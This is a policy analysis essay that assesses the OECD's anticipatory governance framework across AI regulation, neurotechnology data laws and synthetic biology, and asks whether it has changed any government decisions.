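*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a study of European AI policy, suggests that enforcement may matter more than the design of the rules. The researchers used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that brings out both disagreement and common ground among experts. They invited 203 specialists, and 29 responded in mid-2024. Of these, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, including 12 who answered both.

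In the first round, 81% of the experts thought AI was likely to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. While 86% considered robust global governance by 2030 desirable, only 28% thought it likely. The experts also wanted more citizen participation than they expected to get. Ojanen and colleagues call this difference a "desirability-probability gap".

Respondents in the second round rated six options for keeping the EU's AI Act useful as technology changed. Having enough resources for enforcement ranked first, with 84% considering it important. Sandboxes ranked last, though half still considered them important. Eighty percent of respondents also rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation.

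These results are opinions from a small panel. Only two industry respondents took part in the first round and one in the second, and more company representatives might have ranked sandboxes higher and judged self-regulation less harshly. The study also did not measure whether sandboxes work. But the finding on enforcement fits what happened later, when the AI Office needed the staff and authority to question OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. The framework offers much more guidance on designing and revising rules than on paying people to enforce them. A government with a limited budget would probably do better to hire investigators before opening another sandbox.

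### Resilience when nobody can estimate the risk

In a December 2026 post on the OECD's AI website, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé argue for policies that can help even when officials cannot say how likely an AI incident is. They distinguish risk, where analysts can estimate both likelihood and severity, from uncertainty, where at least one estimate is unreliable. Many AI risks belong in the second category because there is little historical evidence, the models change quickly, and their behaviour in tests does not always predict their behaviour in use.

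The post presents a short guide for policymakers, supported by the Montreal research institute Mila. The guide proposes that governments make society more resilient instead of focusing only on predicting probabilities and impacts. They would reduce vulnerabilities, stop harm from spreading and keep the ability to change course as they learn.

In the Medicare breach, for example, the portal had a flaw that let outsiders run commands on the server without a password. Services Australia could have looked for such flaws without estimating how likely an AI agent was to exploit one, and fixing them would also have protected the site from human hackers.

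The proposal is more a complement to anticipation than an alternative to it. It is directed against risk assessment that depends on reliable probabilities, and foresight does not depend on them. Officials cannot fix every weakness, but they can use foresight to decide which to fix first. Keeping the ability to change course also resembles Collingridge's original advice to prefer choices that are easy to reverse.

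Resilience and duties on developers could compete for funding. But a government that relied on resilience alone would leave hospitals, agencies and small firms to pay for defences against systems that other companies built. Duties on developers would spread that cost more fairly. They would also help with harms that are too large or too fast to recover from, where resilience offers the least protection.

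## Neurotechnology, synthetic biology and health, and the evidence of use

The OECD has worked out the framework in most detail for neurotechnology, which ranges from implants for people with paralysis to headbands that measure brain waves. Paweł Świeboda of the International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, told Science|Business at the 2024 meeting in Paris that cheap headbands cannot yet decode specific thoughts but can already detect a person's mood. The fear is that employers will make staff wear the headbands, or that technology companies will use the recordings to choose advertisements.

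### The neurotechnology toolkit

The 2019 Recommendation has nine principles, and 39 countries had adhered to it by April 2024. That month, the OECD published a toolkit that turned the principles into 13 goals, grouped under the framework's five elements. Five goals fall under guiding values: the public good, safety and security, inclusion and access, data privacy, and cognitive liberty, which means people's control over their own brains and mental experiences. The other four elements have two goals each. For every goal, the OECD lists possible actions, gives examples and refers to the relevant principles.

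For the data privacy goal, for example, officials begin by reviewing whether their laws and voluntary rules cover the new risks. If they find gaps, they could extend existing rules on biometric data to inferences about mental states, or give "neural data" special protection, including protection against discrimination. They could also require informed, specific and revocable consent, and encourage technical standards such as encrypting recordings and processing them on the device. The maker of a concentration headband would then keep most recordings off its servers and ask users separately before using any to train an AI model.

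The OECD defines neural data very broadly, including any data from sensors of bodily or behavioural activity that could be used to infer a mental state. Heart-rate readings from a watch might therefore count if they revealed stress. This breadth suits a fast-moving field, because the protection covers more data as companies learn to infer more. It also creates uncertainty, since data that look harmless when a company collects them may qualify as neural data a few years later.

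The examples for this goal vary widely in legal force. Since 2011, France has allowed the recording of brain activity only for medical purposes, scientific research or expert evidence in court, and in 2021 it excluded functional MRI scans from use in court. A Japanese research centre published model consent forms in 2024. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is binding but has no specific provisions on brain data, and New Zealand's principles cover data analysis in general. Officials can see from this list what other countries have tried, but not which measures worked.

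### From brain-data principles to law

Chile's experience shows that a principle can be very different from a working rule. The country added "neurorights" to its constitution in 2021, and two years later its Supreme Court ruled against Emotiv, a San Francisco company that sells wireless headsets for recording brain activity. José Muñoz, who contributed to a brief supporting the plaintiff, describes the case in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026). The plaintiff, Guido Girardi, a physician and former senator, had bought a headset and chosen the free licence. He could not get his recordings without paying for a "Pro" licence. The company could keep them in its cloud even after he deleted his account, and could share them for purposes he had not specifically approved. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data.

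The ruling showed that a judge could apply the right. But Chile cannot rely on every headset owner going to court, and companies need to know what consent to ask for before they sell anything. Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, told the Paris meeting that her ministry was still working out how to turn the constitutional rights into "regulation that can be enforceable", Science|Business reported. The toolkit could help most with this task, because its suggestions on consent and deletion are almost as detailed as a regulation needs to be.

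Colorado took a more direct route by passing the first US state law to protect neural data in April 2024, shortly before the ministers met in Paris. According to The Colorado Sun (2025), the bill's sponsor, Cathy Kipp, asked what companies would be able to read from today's data in five years. Stored neural recordings, like stolen encrypted files, become easier to read as technology improves.

California followed Colorado later in 2024. According to LexisNexis' *Legislation regulating neural data picks up steam*, Montana added neurotechnology data to its genetic privacy act in May 2025, and Connecticut's governor signed a similar bill a month later. Vermont became the fifth state in 2026. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* also lists a Delaware bill that legislators had passed but the governor had not yet signed.

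Collins (2026) explains in *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* that most of these states amended an existing privacy law to give neural data the protections for sensitive data. This is quick, and it resembles the OECD's advice to review existing rules first. However, Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* compares four of the laws and finds that their definitions of neural data are related but distinct. Colorado's definition concerns the activity of the brain and nervous system, so it may not cover some of the behavioural data in the OECD's wider definition.

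Enforcement varies too. State attorneys general would enforce most of the bills introduced in 2026, according to Cooley's *Your brain, their rules* (2026), but two Illinois bills and one in Vermont would also let individuals sue. Girardi's case suggests that the right of individuals to sue matters, because he brought it himself. At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case, and it cannot directly regulate medical devices. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, adds that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law.

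Muñoz would prefer laws to focus on how people use brain data rather than where the data come from. He is mainly concerned about basic researchers, who could face a different definition in every state when they collect and share recordings. France's restriction on purposes is an early version of this approach. A law based on use would not fully answer Kipp's question, though. It would also need strict limits on reuse, because a company can collect data for a permitted use and later find a more intrusive one.

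Some governments have started to regulate particular uses. Morrison & Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026) describes California as breaking new ground on the collection of neural data in workplace AI surveillance. In Europe, an independent group that advises the European Commission on ethics wants governments to look beyond data. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* (September 2026) argues that systems combining AI with neurotechnology could infer mental states and then influence them through continuous feedback. A person who consented to every recording might still not notice that influence.

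Legislation has therefore advanced since 2024, when Science|Business found "precious few examples" of laws among many guidelines and declarations. Progress has been uneven, and in the United States it has come from state legislators, who are not parties to the OECD Recommendation. Nova Policy Network's *Operationalizing the OECD Guidelines for Responsible Neurotechnology* warns that the Recommendation may have "no tangible effect" unless countries turn it into policy. It proposes national implementation charters, measures of compliance and an international oversight forum. Measures of compliance would probably help most, because a country can otherwise adhere to the Recommendation without changing anything.

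### What the OECD found in synthetic biology

Synthetic biology applies engineering methods to living things, for example to make bacteria that produce a medicine. In May 2026 the OECD published a study of how governments handle it, *Anticipatory governance for responsible innovation in synthetic biology*, by Sarliève and García. They reviewed policies in OECD members and partner countries and compared five kinds of instrument:

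- national strategies and roadmaps
- public funding and investment
- regulation
- public consultations and platforms that bring different groups together
- advisory and expert bodies.

According to the OECD, governments already have many of these instruments but rarely design them as one system, so the main problem is making them work together. For instance, a government can promise safe and fair innovation in its strategy while its funding agency chooses projects on commercial potential alone. The OECD also cites the EU's Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, Britain's Science and Technology Framework and the US list of critical technologies as signs of growing strategic interest. These examples show that governments think the field is important, but don't establish whether they govern it early or well.

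The table sets the practices that the OECD found under each element beside the weaknesses it reports.

| Element | Practices | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding values | Ethics bodies, codes of conduct, funding criteria, research on social effects | Principles appear in strategies but governments have not fully built them into policy instruments |
| Strategic intelligence | Foresight, horizon scanning, technology assessment | Capacity is fragmented |
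| Stakeholder engagement | Consultations, advisory panels, collaborative platforms | Engagement is often episodic |
| Agile regulation | Sandboxes, pilots, guidance that regulators revise | Regulators' mandates leave gaps and overlap |
| International co-operation | Research partnerships, standards, multilateral dialogue | Countries with little regulatory capacity may be weak links in biosecurity |

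The regulatory weakness is probably the hardest to fix. A bacterium that makes a drug in a sealed tank raises different questions from one that farmers spread on their fields, yet the same laboratory may make both with the same techniques. A medicines agency may be well equipped to regulate the first product and have no authority over the second. A sandbox inside one agency won't solve this, so co-operation between agencies may help more than a new trial.

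The OECD reports that engagement is becoming more institutionalised but also that it is often episodic. Both can be true if a few countries have set up permanent bodies while most still hold occasional consultations. The study's summary does not include the number of countries for either claim, so it is hard to judge how much progress the average government has made.

The Scottish Science Advisory Council's independent *Review of international competition and collaboration opportunities* (2026) supports the general picture of unevenness. It finds a "disconnected strategic landscape" in engineering biology, a term closely related to synthetic biology, and reports that most countries have no government strategy specifically for the field, although the UK, China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea do. The OECD's account of national strategies is more favourable partly because it includes strategies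 for biotechnology as a whole.

The study is also meant to inform an OECD Recommendation on Responsible Innovation in Emerging Biotechnologies. The OECD expected the Recommendation to be ready by the end of 2026, but by early December there was no public sign that it had been adopted. If it follows the five elements closely, it could give them more authority than the framework has, at least in biotechnology.

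### Converging technologies and health

A year before this study, the OECD's *Synthetic biology, AI and automation* (2025) used the framework to guide an assessment of how synthetic biology combines with other technologies. Language models and robots can speed up biological design and make it accessible to more people, including people who would misuse it. The assessment gives concrete cases of what the combined technologies can do and how they might develop, and offers policy options on problems such as biosecurity, data supply and human oversight.

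Officials could easily miss such problems if they rated each technology separately. An AI model that suggests a protein and a laboratory that makes proteins to order may each look manageable, but together they could let someone produce a dangerous substance without much training. However, the assessment mainly provides strategic intelligence. Governments can use it to identify risks, but it does not test whether the framework's other elements would reduce them.

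The OECD and the World Health Organization have developed TArGET Health, the Tool for the Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies in Health. It is meant to help users assess a technology's opportunities and risks in a structured way and decide how to respond. The OECD intends it mainly for policymakers, but also for researchers, companies, health organisations and civil society groups.

Neither organisation appears to have published results from a pilot of TArGET Health. A useful trial would ask two groups of officials to assess the same technology, give the tool to only one group, and compare the problems they identified. Using a technology from ten years ago would be even better, because the organisers could check the answers against what happened. Until someone runs such a trial, it is reasonable to treat TArGET Health as a promising checklist.

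### Has the framework changed any decisions?

Uptake of the framework can mean that a government cites it, that an analyst uses it to organise a study, or that officials make a different decision because of it. Only the last would show that the framework affects how technologies develop.

| Grade of uptake | Public evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | The ministers' welcome in the 2024 Declaration; European Commission research policy | Ministers; the OECD's own account |
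| Used to organise an analysis | The neurotechnology toolkit, the AI paper and the two synthetic biology studies | The OECD |
| Changed a decision | No clear example | None |

No evidence reaches the third grade, because none of the laws, strategies and independent studies discussed here identifies a government decision that the framework changed. Officials may still have used it privately, since civil servants don't always name the documents that influence them. But after more than two and a half years, supporters of the framework should be able to point to at least one budget, law or research programme that would have been different without it.

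The European Commission is the best candidate for use of the framework outside the OECD. The OECD describes "early uptake" in the Commission's research policy and cites a 2024 Commission report, *Embedding anticipatory governance in Europe's transitions*. This justifies a closer look at the Commission's programmes, but the OECD does not say what the Commission did differently, so there is not yet evidence here of a changed decision.

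The neurotechnology laws are weaker evidence of the framework's use than they first appear. Chile's constitutional change and court ruling came before the framework, and so did Colorado's act. Later state laws could owe something to it, but a simpler explanation is that states borrowed from each other, since legislators who want a model usually look first at a neighbour with a similar legal system. A briefing note by Collins in the Vermont legislature's file on its neural data bill presents four American states as examples to learn from.

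Attribution is also difficult because the OECD built the framework partly from practices that governments already had. If a country's policy resembles the framework, the country may have influenced the OECD. Many of the toolkit's examples, like most of the AI initiatives, are older than the framework. Since 2012, the US Food and Drug Administration has advised makers of medical devices before they apply for approval, and France adopted its charter on responsible neurotechnology in 2022.

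The same problem affects the synthetic biology study. The OECD reports five trends "consistent with the OECD Framework", one for each element. But Sarliève and García had already used the five elements to sort the policies, and almost any active government will have some policy that fits each heading. A more demanding test would be whether countries that do well on all five elements manage synthetic biology better than others. That would require a measure of success independent of the framework, such as how quickly regulators close a known safety gap.

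The OECD is also the main assessor of its own framework. David Winickoff, who presented the draft framework in 2023, was one of two officials who oversaw the synthetic biology study. Of the 45 works in the study's reference list, 27 are OECD publications, including joint ones. None of this is improper. The OECD has unusual access to governments, naturally builds on its own standards, and was willing to report that implementation is uneven. However, its staff have little reason to ask whether governments would do just as well with another framework or with none, and an outside evaluator would be more likely to do so.

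### Is the framework too abstract?

Science|Business called the framework "rather high-level and abstract", but added that this was perhaps inevitable. A single text covering quantum computers, brain implants and engineered bacteria has to be general, and the OECD accepts that the context of each technology determines how governments apply the elements. On this view, the framework should provide a common structure, and toolkits should supply the detail.

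The neurotechnology toolkit partly supports this. Advice to process brain data on the device is much more useful to a regulator than advice to embed values in innovation. But like the framework, the toolkit has little guidance on how to choose when values conflict. The OECD suggests both limits on how people use neural data, under data privacy, and platforms where researchers share data openly, under international co-operation. A government can do both, for example by giving researchers controlled access, but someone still has to decide how much privacy to give up for research.

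More toolkits would help but would not be enough. Each should include at least one hard case, with the options a government considered, the one it chose and what happened afterwards. Chile's attempt to turn a constitutional right into regulation would be a good case, and an official could learn more from it than from another list of principles.

The stocktaking foreseen in the Declaration, between 2029 and 2034, could collect this kind of evidence. It is meant to cover progress under the Declaration, so the OECD would need to make sure that it also covers the framework. The OECD would also need to start well before 2029, because officials move jobs and few will remember why they made a decision five years earlier. It could ask governments now to record when they use the framework, what they decide and what they would probably have done without it. It should then give those records to evaluators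 who had no part in writing the framework, and publish the cases in which the framework made no difference along with the successes.
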